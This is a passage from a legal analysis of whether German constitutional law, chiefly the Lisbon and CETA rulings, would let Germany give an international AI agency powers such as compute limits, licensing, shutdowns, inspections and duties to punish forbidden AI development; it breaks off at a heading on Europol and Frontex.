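| Setting compute limits | The state bans training above a fixed amount of compute | Scher and colleagues | Duty on the state |
| Licensing training runs | Inspectors approve a run before it starts | Scher and colleagues | Decision binding companies |
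| Inspecting civilian data centres | Inspectors and devices check how operators use chips | Baker and colleagues | Inspection |
| Ordering a shutdown | The agency pauses a run or disables chips | Scher and colleagues | Decision binding companies |
| Inspecting military sites | Inspectors check sensitive sites under tighter security | Scher and colleagues | Inspection |
| Requiring criminal penalties | The state punishes forbidden AI research | Scher and colleagues | Duty on the state |
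| Authorising force | States may attack AI facilities, and other parties may not retaliate | Scher and colleagues | Duty on the state to tolerate the action |
| Collecting money | States pay contributions | Scher and colleagues | Duty on the state |
| Regulating what models may say | The state applies international standards to models' output | No direct source | Duty on the state, if a treaty included it |
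| Changing its own rules | The agency alters limits and definitions | Scher and colleagues | The form of the rule it changes |

Negotiators could change the form of several of these powers. For example, the certification plan of Trager and colleagues would allow a German regulator to license training runs under German law. But chip registration becomes more than a reporting duty if the agency must approve each sale or move. Shutdown is the hardest power to make less intrusive. The MIRI draft does not specify who receives a pause order, so a treaty could address it to the German government, which would then order the company to stop. A remote switch would bypass German authorities unless its use required German consent.

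The terms of inspections can also be negotiated. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not settle the details of nuclear inspections. Each state negotiated them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Germany could use a similar agreement with an AI agency to require a German escort for inspectors.

A compute limit has the same legal form at any level, but the level determines how many people it affects. MIRI compares its 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as an international reference for identifying the most powerful systems. That is 100 to 1,000 times the level at which MIRI's ban begins, and few universities could come near it.

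The MIRI draft only loosely defines the power to require criminal penalties. It obliges states to set penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter forbidden research, and to amend their laws where necessary, but it does not expressly require prison sentences. However, Scher and colleagues cite an American law that punishes the disclosure of nuclear secrets with imprisonment, and they suggest that states might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

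The clause on force could affect Germany even if it sent no troops, because the draft allows action against parties as well as outsiders. Germany would be promising in advance not to retaliate for a measured attack on a facility on its territory. The financial clause would burden Germany less, because only members of the Executive Council pay assessed contributions. Germany would owe none as an ordinary party, and the draft has no levy on companies.

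The MIRI draft contains no rule on what models may say. Its closest provision restricts researchers by forbidding states to support the teaching or publication of prohibited research. The certification plan could affect models' answers if it set standards on algorithmic bias or AI-enabled propaganda, which Trager and colleagues include among the harms that call for international rules.

The last power lets the agency alter the others after Germany has joined. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the Technical Body can change compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. Quick changes are useful because better training methods make a fixed limit less effective. Germany would have to adjust its own rules to a new limit. A change to the list of approved techniques would have a more direct effect,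 because inspectors could refuse a German company's training run on that basis.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

No international AI body operating in late 2026 held any of these eleven powers. The United Nations had a discussion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that summer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China also wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

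On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. These requests come closest to the inspection powers, but they do not amount to a plan for licensing or shutdowns.

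Even a modest role for the UN was controversial. Two days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. In Washington, President Trump and leading technology executives had agreed in September on an arrangement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

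Some pressure for a stronger body came from the AI industry. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a more formal plan, Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency that the United States and China would negotiate and establish by 2028.

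Governments would probably not give an agency all these powers at once. MIRI expects its proposed treaty to follow earlier stages in which the United States and China track hardware at home, exchange limited information and test verification methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes trial audits of the largest data centres and an agency that could grow out of the AI summits and the network of national AI safety institutes. On either route, Germany would probably have to decide on reporting duties and inspections well before any treaty required it to accept foreign licences or shutdown orders.

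## Whether limits written for the EU apply to a body outside it

The Lisbon judgment rests largely on Article 23 of the Basic Law, which covers only European integration. An AI agency would probably be a separate organisation with the United States and China as members, so Germany would have to join it under another article. The choice of article determines how many votes approval needs, but it is less clear whether it also changes which powers Germany may hand over.

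### Four ways for Germany to join

If the agency could only impose duties on Germany as a state, an ordinary treaty under Article 59(2) would be enough. The Bundestag approves such a treaty by a majority of the votes cast. The Bundesrat has the same say as it would over a German statute on the same subject. On some subjects its consent is required, and on the rest the Bundestag can override its objection. The limits on transferring sovereign powers do not apply because Germany transfers none, but the act of approval must comply with the rest of the Basic Law. In 2015 the Court held that parliament may pass a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, even if Germany then breaches international law, so a newly elected majority could still change German law on AI.

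An agency that itself licensed training runs, or switched off chips in a German data centre, would need Germany to transfer sovereign powers to it under Article 24(1), which also takes a federal statute. The Court accepted in its 1981 Eurocontrol decision that a simple majority is enough for this, even though the transfer changes who exercises public authority in Germany. Oddly, Germany would probably need more parliamentary votes to give the EU new licensing powers than to give the same powers to a body run by two foreign governments.

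Article 24(2) lets Germany join a system of mutual collective security. In a 1994 judgment on military missions, the Court described such a system as an organisation whose members owe each other peace and gain security in return. An agency whose members promised to act together against any state building superintelligence might fit that description, but one that only counted chips and inspected data centres would hardly do so. The act of approval again needs only a simple majority, but the Bundestag would still have to approve each deployment of German troops.

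Article 23 would apply if the EU itself ran the agency. If the EU already had the necessary powers, Germany would need no new statute, because its approval of the EU treaties covers their use. New powers would need a statute with the Bundesrat's consent. If they altered the content of the Basic Law, the statute would need the votes of 420 of the 630 members of the Bundestag and 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat. The same requirements can apply to a treaty outside EU law that has close ties to the Union, as the Court decided in 2020 when it struck down the first act of approval for the Unified Patent Court for lack of a two-thirds majority. These requirements could also apply to an agency that supplemented the EU's own AI rules, but probably not to a worldwide agency.

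| Route | When it fits | German law and majority | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty, Article 59(2) | The agency only imposes duties on Germany | Act of approval by simple majority; the Bundesrat's role depends on the subject | The Basic Law as a whole, but no special limits on transfers |
| Transfer, Article 24(1) | The agency's decisions take effect inside Germany | Statute by simple majority; the Bundesrat's role depends on the subject | Specific powers only; constitutional identity |
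| Collective security, Article 24(2) | Members keep the peace together | Act of approval by simple majority; the Bundesrat's role depends on the subject | Bundestag approval of each troop deployment; constitutional identity |
| EU measure, Article 23 | The EU runs the agency, or the treaty has close ties to the EU | No new statute for existing EU powers; for new ones, a statute with the Bundesrat's consent and often two-thirds majorities | All the limits in the Lisbon judgment |

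### Whether the limits carry over

The best argument that the Lisbon limits apply outside the EU rests on the eternity clause. The clause binds every German state body, and parliament cannot override it even with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A transfer under Article 24(1) needs only a simple majority, so it cannot override the clause either. On this argument, it does not matter that Article 24, unlike Article 23, does not refer to the clause.

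Much of the case law behind the limits is also older than the present Article 23, which dates from 1992. The German Federal Constitutional Court ties its review to constitutional identity in paragraph 208, and there it cites a 1974 decision on European Community law that it made under Article 24(1). The rule that the Bundestag must approve each troop deployment comes from the 1994 judgment on missions connected with NATO and the United Nations.

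Several passages of the Lisbon judgment cover more than the EU. In paragraph 231 the Court discusses transfers to "the European Union or other supranational organisations". The older translation has "intergovernmental institutions", which is closer to the German term used in Article 24(1). In paragraph 256, where it rules out a substantial transfer of control over taxes and other levies, the Court refers to "a supranational organisation" and does not name the EU.

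The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) was more explicit in a later judgment on CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada. It rejected the idea that a special German statute could legitimise sovereign acts "by the European Union or other international organisations" that exceed their treaties. It added that parliament cannot cure a violation of constitutional identity at all. The case concerned only the EU, so the outcome did not depend on the mention of other organisations, but the judges evidently saw no reason to treat them differently.

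On the other side, much of the Lisbon reasoning depends on how much the EU does. Under paragraph 262, the democratic standards that the EU must meet rise with the extent of its powers and its freedom in using them. The structural deficit described in paragraph 264 arises only when those powers approach those of a federal government. The powers of an agency that dealt only with advanced AI would fall far short of that, and the Bundestag would still decide almost everything it decides now. The Court was also worried about institutions that extend their own powers, but a treaty could guard against that with a narrow mandate. Article 23 also sets conditions for how the EU itself is built, while Article 24 sets none for other organisations.

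These arguments are strong for restricted powers, because the case against transferring those powers depends on how much room German politics keeps. They are weak for closed powers, since a body that could send German soldiers abroad would violate the Basic Law even if it did nothing else. A narrow agency might also lack a source of legitimacy that the EU has. The Court accepted the EU's legitimacy partly because a directly elected European Parliament supplements the national parliaments, and an agency run by two governments would have no similar body.

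A recent case about the World Health Organization (WHO) tested the question only weakly. In June 2024 the WHO's members adopted changes to the International Health Regulations, which set out how states respond to health emergencies. The Bundestag approved them in November 2025 and the Bundesrat in December. The complainants argued that the changes gave the WHO and its Director-General legislative and executive power, and that this violated their right to vote and Germany's constitutional identity. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up the complaint, holding in its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026) that the complainants had not shown any transfer of power to the WHO that the Basic Law forbids.

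The judges did not suggest that voters can use the Lisbon arguments only against the EU, but they did not need to settle the matter because they rejected the complaint as poorly reasoned. They also had little to examine in the new rules, since the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. A complaint about an agency that could halt a training run would be much harder to decide.

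In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against the same reforms because the negotiations had not yet produced anything to challenge. Opponents of an AI agency would likewise have to wait until both chambers had passed the act of approval before bringing a complaint.

### The CETA decisions

CETA is the closest test so far because the judges had to assess committees outside the EU's own institutions that could make binding decisions. It is an imperfect test because Germany acted through its vote in the Council of the EU, so the Court applied Article 23. About 193,000 people filed constitutional complaints, and the parliamentary group DIE LINKE brought a dispute between organs of the state.

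The agreement sets up a Joint Committee, co-chaired by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner. The EU and Canada must both agree to every decision, and the decisions bind them, subject to any necessary internal procedures. The committee can amend protocols and many of the annexes. Protocols and annexes together make up the largest part of the agreement. The committee can also add new categories to the definition of intellectual property rights and interpret the agreement in ways that bind the tribunals hearing investors' claims.

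The complainants sought an injunction to stop Germany from agreeing to apply CETA provisionally, before all the national parliaments had voted. On 13 October, one day after the hearing, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) said it could not rule out that CETA's committees violated the principle of democracy. The text left unclear whether the parties had to approve changes to the annexes, and Germany had no seat of its own on the committees. The member states could influence them only by fixing the EU's position beforehand in the Council, where a qualified majority normally decides. Germany could be outvoted there and have to carry out a decision it had opposed. The judges thought democratic control would probably be secure only if Germany had to approve any committee decision affecting the member states' powers or the scope of European integration.

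They still refused the injunction, because the whole agreement might have collapsed and damaged the reliability of Germany and the EU as negotiating partners. Instead they relied on three safeguards:

- Provisional application would leave out matters for which the EU probably had no power, such as investment protection.
- Germany would have a say over the committee's decisions. The Court suggested requiring a unanimous Council position before the committee changed an annex.
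- Germany would be able to end provisional application on its own, and would tell the other parties so.

The governments responded on 28 October. The Council and the member states declared that they would adopt their position "by common accord" whenever a committee decision fell within the member states' powers. The European Commission declared that it did not intend to propose any amendment or binding interpretation before the German proceedings ended. Germany and Austria declared that they could end provisional application, which began in September 2017.

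In the 2021 case, DIE LINKE argued that the Bundestag should have passed a special statute authorising the government's vote in the Council. The Court dismissed the application as inadmissible because the Basic Law provides for no such statute. It also noted that the Bundestag had debated CETA at length and told the government to keep the member states' powers out of the agreement's provisional application.

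The main proceedings ended in February 2022, when the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected the remaining complaints as manifestly unfounded. The judges still doubted that the committees had enough democratic legitimacy, but they left the question open because the 2016 declarations had removed the danger for the time being. They read the "common accord" statement more broadly than its wording, as covering every position on a committee decision, so each decision needed the consent of the German representative in the Council. The Bundestag approved CETA in December 2022.

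The consumer organisation foodwatch, which had helped to organise one of the complaints, claimed in *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022) that the committee may not decide without the German government and the Bundestag. This goes further than the Court, which required only the consent of the government's representative. The Bundestag can influence that representative, but the order does not give it a vote on each committee decision.

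CETA also complicates the distinction between treaty duties and transfers of sovereign powers. The agreement bars individuals from relying on it directly in national courts, so the committee's decisions bind the parties and not companies. The judges still saw a possible threat to constitutional identity, perhaps because the EU's agreements bind its members as EU law, which the Bundestag cannot override with a later statute. If that is why, an agency that Germany joined by an ordinary treaty would cause less concern.

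A German veto over an AI agency's binding decisions can remove the constitutional problem, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give Germany no such veto unless it joined the Executive Council.

### When the EU joins in Germany's place

Germany might never vote on joining an AI agency, because the EU could join instead. The EU has already done this with an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the European Commission signed for the EU. The convention covers many of the same subjects as the EU's AI Act, and only the EU may conclude agreements that could affect its common rules.

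The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no licensing or inspection powers and does not cover national defence, so none of the reserved areas is at serious risk. But it shows how the Bundestag could lose its vote, because the convention binds Germany through EU law once the EU concludes it, without a German act of approval.

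The German Federal Constitutional Court examined a similar change in paragraphs 370 to 376 of the Lisbon judgment. The EU and its members had shared power over trade in services and the commercial side of intellectual property, and they had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) together. The Lisbon Treaty made these powers exclusive to the EU. According to the Court, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat would therefore no longer approve such trade agreements under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, even though these agreements can fundamentally change a country's internal order. Only the EU would vote in WTO bodies, and Germany could no longer be a party to WTO disputes or negotiate on these subjects for itself.

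The judges accepted the change on the understanding that the treaty could not force Germany out of the WTO. Member states had to keep a legal and diplomatic presence there so that they could take part in debates on fundamental social and economic questions and explain the results at home. The Court also held that the constitution requires the government to inform both chambers about the topics of world trade talks and the EU's negotiating instructions.

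The same reasoning supports a German seat in an AI agency that takes fundamental decisions, even if the EU casts the vote. This inference is uncertain because Germany already belonged to the WTO, and the Court did not require it to join every new organisation that the EU joins.

If the EU concluded an agreement alone, the Bundestag's greatest loss would be the power to refuse it. When the EU and its members conclude an agreement together, each country has to ratify it, and even a region can cause delay. In October 2016 Wallonia held up the signing of CETA by refusing the Belgian government permission to sign. When the EU acts alone, the Council usually decides by qualified majority, and the European Parliament votes in place of the national parliaments. German voters would then have no act of approval to challenge in the Constitutional Court. They could still challenge the German representative's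 vote in the Council, as they did over CETA, but a German vote against would not stop the other members from approving the agreement.

The Bundestag would keep its rights in EU matters under Article 23. The government must inform it early and take its opinion into account in negotiations on EU legislation. The Federal Constitutional Court also lists parliamentary questions, inquiries, legal action before the European Court of Justice and a vote of no confidence among its rights. These rights are in some ways stronger than those the Bundestag has in ordinary foreign policy, which belongs mainly to the government. They give it influence over the EU's decision but not a veto.

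The EU's exclusive powers can also be wider than German judges expect. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court thought that the EU probably lacked full power to make treaties on maritime transport, professional qualifications and labour protection. Seven months later, in an opinion on a similar agreement with Singapore, the European Court of Justice found that all three belonged to the EU alone. The German court held in 2022 that this opinion did not affect the CETA case. But it doubted whether Article 23 would allow the EU to have comprehensive power over trade treaties, which might weaken the member states' own standing in international law.

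An agency with wide powers would probably need both the EU and its member states as parties, because rules for AI companies overlap with EU law, while the member states keep responsibility for national security and most criminal law. Germany would then join alongside the EU, and the Bundestag would vote on an act of approval. In paragraph 376 the Court describes such parallel membership as a possible model for other international organisations. The Bundestag is most likely to have no vote on an agency that only sets standards for civilian AI, because the EU might join it without the member states.

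## Criminal law and treaty duties to punish forbidden AI development

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would oblige Germany to punish forbidden AI research, which brings it into criminal law, the first of the five reserved areas. In paragraphs 253 and 352 to 366 of the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court explains why this area needs protection and which conditions the EU must meet to legislate in it. These passages concern the EU, so they apply to an AI agency only by analogy.

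### Why punishment is a national decision

In paragraph 355, the Court treats moral condemnation as part of every criminal provision. A thief is publicly judged to have done wrong, whereas a driver who parks illegally only pays a fine. The Court calls the choice of what to punish a fundamental decision, for which an elected parliament has to take responsibility.

Paragraph 253 applies the cultural argument for the reserved areas to criminal law. The judges cite European Court of Human Rights case law on criminal trials as evidence that European nations share some ideas about fair procedure and differ on others. In their view, shared values settle only a limited number of questions about what to punish, and national democratic debate should decide the rest.

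The argument is weaker for some criminal laws than for others, as the judges partly concede. According to paragraph 363, outside control of criminal law is more damaging the more closely the values behind a rule are tied to a people's historical experience or religious traditions. German law on Holocaust denial is an example. A ban on training a model above a fixed amount of compute has no such history in any country. On this reasoning, an AI offence would be one of the easier parts of criminal law to harmonise, although a prison sentence for it would restrict liberty as much as any other.

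Germany can also have a duty to other states to punish certain acts. Under paragraph 357, international law may limit parliament's choice of whether to punish an act, above all for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Scher and colleagues raise the idea of classing attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. If general international law came to do so, paragraph 357 would support a German duty to punish them. A treaty among some states would not be enough to create such a rule.

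### The conditions on the EU's powers

The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU two ways to require criminal penalties, both through directives, which set minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. Under Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU can define offences and penalties in listed areas of serious cross-border crime, such as terrorism, drug trafficking, corruption and computer crime. Under Article 83(2), it can do so in any field it has already harmonised, if common criminal law is essential to making its policy in that field effective.

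In paragraph 358, the German judges reject the idea that criminal law, at its core, is a technical instrument for making international cooperation work. They therefore require a strict reading of both powers and a special justification for them.

The listed crimes must have a cross-border dimension, which under the treaty can result from their nature or impact or from "a special need to combat them on a common basis". Read alone, the last phrase could cover anything the EU institutions wanted to punish. The Court therefore holds in paragraph 359 that the need has to come from the crimes themselves, for example because offenders exploit the fact that each state's law enforcement stops at its borders.

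Article 83(2) worried the judges more because the EU harmonises law in so many fields that its power to add criminal penalties was "potentially limitless". They upheld the provision only because the treaty's wording allows a narrow reading. Under paragraph 362 of the judgment, the EU must clearly establish that an enforcement deficit exists and that only criminal penalties can remove it. It would probably have to show, for instance, that fines and the withdrawal of licences had failed or were bound to fail.

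Minimum rules should address only the cross-border side of an offence, so that member states have room for their own choices. The judges suggest that a directive could cover one variant of an offence and leave the rest to national law.

The Council can add new areas to the list of crimes in response to developments in crime, if all the governments agree and the European Parliament consents. In paragraph 363, the Court calls this a blanket authorisation. Using it amounts to giving the EU a new power, so the German government may agree only after the German parliament has passed a statute. The German parliament would also have to pass a statute before the governments could switch decisions about the list from unanimity to majority voting.

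The final safeguard is the "emergency brake", which lets a government refer a draft directive to the European Council of heads of state or government if it thinks the draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. This suspends the legislative procedure. If the leaders reach agreement within four months, the draft returns to the Council. If they do not, nine or more member states can go ahead without the country that used the brake. Under paragraph 365, the German representative must act on the Bundestag's instructions when using the brake, and also on the Bundesrat's where the rules on legislation require it. An AI agency would have no such brake unless negotiators wrote one into its treaty.

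### Personal guilt

The Court places one rule of criminal law, the guilt principle (*Schuldprinzip*), beyond any transfer of powers. Under this principle, the state may punish only people who are personally to blame for what they did. The Court derives it from human dignity in paragraph 364, reasoning that people can decide freely between right and wrong, so the state may condemn them only for their own choices. The principle therefore belongs to Germany's constitutional identity, and the Court applied it in a 2015 decision on extradition.

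For AI offences, the principle rules out strict liability. Suppose an engineer runs one part of a training job, and the whole job exceeds the legal limit. Germany could punish the engineer only if they knew this or, if the statute covered negligence, carelessly failed to notice. It also could not convict a manager just because a subordinate broke the rules.

German criminal law punishes only human beings, but the law on regulatory offences allows fines against companies. Since the draft by Scher and colleagues does not expressly require prison, Germany could meet at least part of the duty with such fines.

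### The sanctions offence of 2022

The requirement of a German statute was tested in 2022, when the EU added violations of its sanctions to the list of crimes. The EU had adopted several packages of sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the member states, which had to enforce them, did so unevenly. According to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Entwurf eines Beschlusses des Rates über die Feststellung* (Bundestag, 2022), two member states could impose only fines, definitions and penalties differed considerably, and there were very few prosecutions across the EU.

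The European Commission proposed the change on 25 May 2022 and the European Parliament consented on 7 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/xxxx of ... October 2022 on identifying the violation* (2022). Germany's representative in the Council still could not agree. In 2009, the German parliament had written the Court's requirement into section 7 of the Responsibility for Integration Act, under which the representative must vote against any extension of the list until a German statute is in force. The representative may not even abstain, presumably because an abstention does not block a unanimous decision in the Council.

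The government's bill reached the Bundestag on 19 September. A week later, the committee on EU affairs held a public hearing on this bill alone, as the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2022) shows. By 7 October the statute was before the Bundesrat, combined with an amendment to the Infection Protection Act, according to Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tagesordnung der 1025. Sitzung des Bundesrates am 07.10.2022* (2022). The EU Council adopted its decision on 28 November, unanimously according to European Sanctions' *EU Council unanimously adopts decision to criminalise violation of EU sanctions* (2022).

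In *Zustimmungsgesetz zur Erweiterung des Straftatenkatalogs in Art. 83 AEUV mit einem Beschluss*, an opinion for the hearing, the law professor Mayer (2022) calls the German requirement unique in the EU. The requirement gives the Bundestag and the Bundesrat a veto in European lawmaking. Mayer sees no legal objection to the new area of crime and no reason to require a two-thirds majority. He argues that the choice is political once the treaty's criteria are met.

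The Council's draft decision, which the Bundestag printed with the bill, partly matches the German judges' reasoning. Its preamble treats the nature of the crimes, their impact and the special need for common action as linked criteria that must be assessed together. That is close to paragraph 359 of the Lisbon judgment, whereas Mayer thinks meeting one of the three is enough. But the preamble also justifies the step as a way to make the EU's sanctions policy effective, which comes close to the use of criminal law that the judges had warned against. Its stronger arguments are that most member states already treated sanctions violations as crimes and that violations could threaten international peace.

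The German safeguard worked procedurally, since the government had to obtain a statute before it could vote in favour. The statute covered only the draft of 30 June, apart from corrections to the language, so a change of substance would have needed another statute. But the governments had settled the text before the Bundestag received the bill, and the Bundestag could only accept or reject it. According to the bill itself, the Council decision contained no details of the future offences, so members had to approve the new power without knowing how the EU would use it.

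The Commission's proposal for a directive, which the Bundestag also published, is dated 2 December, only four days after the Council's decision. The Council approved the directive on 12 April 2024 (Rat der Europäischen Union, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2024). This time a qualified majority was enough, and Germany did not have to pass a statute before voting.

German law already met most of the directive's requirements, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, but an early change of government stopped the bill covering the rest. Germany missed the deadline of 20 May 2025, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings in July. The Bundestag passed the necessary act on 15 January 2026 and the Bundesrat let it through on 30 January, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026). Parliament could still shape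 the details by then, but refusing to act would have left Germany in breach of EU law, so the decisive vote was the one in 2022, before anyone had drafted the offences.

### A treaty duty to punish unlicensed training runs

The mildest way to create an AI offence by treaty would be to oblige Germany to punish anyone who starts a large training run without a licence. The Lisbon judgment would allow Germany to accept this duty, because nobody would go to prison under the treaty itself. The Bundestag would have to pass a criminal statute and choose the penalties, and German prosecutors and courts would apply it. A later Bundestag could repeal the statute. Paragraph 253 of the judgment supports this reading, because its strict conditions apply to transfers of power that go beyond cooperation between governments. Germany has already accepted treaty duties to punish, for example under the Chemical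 Weapons Convention.

The offence would be familiar to German lawyers because section 327 of the Criminal Code already punishes operating a nuclear installation without the required licence.

Article 103(2) of the Basic Law also restricts how parliament writes the offence. The state may punish an act only if a law defined it as an offence before the person committed it, and the definition must be precise enough for people to know what is forbidden. A compute limit fits this rule well because a laboratory can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty's definition of superintelligence is a poor basis for an offence because it depends on what a model can do, which developers may not know until they have trained it.

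A treaty duty to punish forbidden AI development does not transfer power over criminal law, since German law changes only if the Bundestag changes it. But a treaty that fixed both the offence and the exact penalty could leave the Bundestag little real choice but to enact a decision made elsewhere, which is what the judges feared in the EU. Negotiators could largely avoid this problem by leaving the penalties to each state.

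If the duty came through an EU directive, the grade would change: the power would be restricted, and every condition in the Lisbon judgment would apply. It would be fairly easy to show a cross-border dimension, because a dangerous model could cause harm far from the data centre that trained it and developers could move to countries with weaker penalties. But the EU would also need a legal basis. "Computer crime" is on the list, and a legislator might try to fit unlicensed training under it. On the narrow reading that the Court demands, the term probably does not cover merely using too many chips. The EU would then have to add a new area of crime, which would first require a German statute, or prove an enforcement deficit under Article 83(2).

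### An offence with a movable compute limit

The draft treaty lets the agency change compute limits at short notice, so a German offence tied to those limits could change just as fast. Suppose Germany made it a crime to exceed "the limit currently set by the agency". On Monday a German company starts an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On Tuesday the agency lowers the limit to 10²³ FLOP. The company's engineers now risk prison if they let the run continue past the new limit, even though the German parliament never decided that this conduct deserves punishment.

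Two sets of rules would obstruct a treaty that let an agency redefine the offence without a vote in Germany. The first is the ban on blanket authorisations. The German Federal Constitutional Court required a statute even for adding an area of crime to the EU's list, and letting an agency change the definition of an offence would go further.

Article 103(2) is the other obstacle, and it applies even if the agency receives no sovereign powers. In a 2016 decision on beef labelling, the Court struck down an offence because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules were punishable. In 2020 it upheld a comparable offence in food law because parliament had itself described the punishable conduct precisely enough. Parliament may therefore leave details to others, but it must make the main decision about what is punishable itself.

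German sanctions law shows that an offence can depend on a list that changes often. When the EU adds a person to a sanctions list, paying that person can become a crime in Germany without a new German statute. The act of January 2026, in the version published by the Bundestag, also attaches legal consequences to the UN Security Council's own list. But it does so only for sanctions under resolutions that the act cites by number, so parliament has decided in advance which resolutions count.

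German law gave people a grace period to adjust to new financial sanctions. When the government proposed to abolish it, the Bundesrat warned of practical problems, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen* (2025). An AI training run that lasts for months would need a similar grace period, or at least a rule for runs already under way.

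The comparison with sanctions is also imperfect. Germany can block new EU sanctions because they need a unanimous decision of the governments, but it would have no vote on the compute limit unless it belonged to the agency's Executive Council.

An offence that follows the agency's limit is therefore restricted if the German statute sets firm bounds. For example, parliament could let the limit move between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, require publication in Germany and exempt anyone who had no time to react. If the agency could set any limit and German criminal law followed automatically, the power would be closed.

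Parliament could also separate the emergency measure from the criminal offence. A German regulator could order the company to stop as soon as the agency lowered the limit, and the criminal statute would punish only people who knowingly disobeyed the order. The agency would get a quick response, and the engineers would know what they had to do to avoid punishment.

### An agency that prosecutes or punishes people itself

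The nearest precedent for an agency with its own prosecutors is the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Lisbon Treaty allowed the EU to create it, at first only for crimes against the EU's financial interests, such as subsidy fraud. The German judges described this possibility in paragraph 354 and raised no separate objection to it. The governments could not agree unanimously, so a group of member states, including Germany, set up the office under a 2017 regulation, and it began work in June 2021.

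The office depends heavily on national law. Delegated prosecutors in each participating country lead the investigations, mostly under that country's rules of procedure. They bring charges in national courts for offences that national parliaments have enacted. German judges therefore decide the guilt and sentence of anyone the office prosecutes in Germany. The EU could extend the office's powers to other serious cross-border crimes, but section 7 of the Responsibility for Integration Act, which Mayer quotes in full, requires a German statute before Germany may agree.

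An AI agency with prosecutors of this kind could bring cases only for narrowly defined cross-border offences in German law, and German courts would have to try them. Even then, it would have weaker democratic legitimacy than the EU office.

Germany almost certainly could not give the agency the power to convict and imprison people under the agency's own rules. In paragraph 363, the Court describes the member states' power over criminal law as in principle not open to European integration. An agency that wrote the offence, investigated the suspect and passed sentence would take over nearly all of that power. Article 104(2) of the Basic Law also allows only a judge to decide on imprisonment, and the guilt principle would apply to every conviction.

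The International Criminal Court is a partial exception. Germany has accepted that this court can sentence people to prison, and paragraph 357 of the Lisbon judgment mentions the development of international criminal justice without objection. But independent judges decide its cases, a treaty defines its few crimes, and it acts only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute. A court on the same model for attempts to build superintelligence might therefore count as restricted rather than closed. It would have to be separate from the agency. Article 16(2) of the Basic Law lets Germany extradite its citizens only to EU member states and international courts, so Germany could not hand a German developer over to American or Chinese prosecutors.

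Fines on companies raise fewer difficulties. The European Commission already fines companies for breaking competition law, and EU law does not class these fines as criminal. Germany could probably give an AI agency a similar power on strict conditions, including court review. Since only companies and large institutions can afford the biggest training runs, an agency might need little more than this power.

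## Police powers and the policing of computing hardware

An agency that limits compute has to send inspectors into data centres, and an operator will eventually refuse them entry. The Lisbon judgment gives little guidance on what is allowed then, because paragraph 252 reserves the police monopoly on force to the state without setting a test for it. The limit on what is allowed has to come from the judgment's general argument about democracy and from the arrangements Germany has accepted in practice.

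### What the democracy argument implies for the police

The German Federal Constitutional Court said nothing more about the police, perhaps because the Lisbon Treaty gave it little to object to. The treaty created no European police force and left coercive measures to national authorities.

Treating the police like the army and closing the area completely would not fill the gap well. The strict rule on troops protects the Bundestag's vote on each deployment, and no German parliament votes on police raids. Parliaments pass the police statutes, ministers answer for the officers who apply them, and judges approve the most serious measures. If the ruling protects anything in this field, it is probably this combination of parliamentary, ministerial and judicial control.

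Paragraph 249 supports the same conclusion. It lists "the monopoly on the use of military and non-military force" next to the conditions for serious interference with fundamental rights. Foreign inspections can often meet the test of cross-border need in paragraph 251, because states that distrust each other will not rely on a German official's word about a German data centre. The use of force by foreign officers usually fails that test, because the German police can force entry to the data centre themselves.

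The Court's concern about responsibility in paragraph 247 also applies here. The Länder run most of Germany's police. If officers from Hesse break down a door in Frankfurt, the opposition in Hesse's parliament can question the interior minister, and voters can remove the government. Neither group could hold the head of an international AI agency to account in these ways.

### Europol and Frontex

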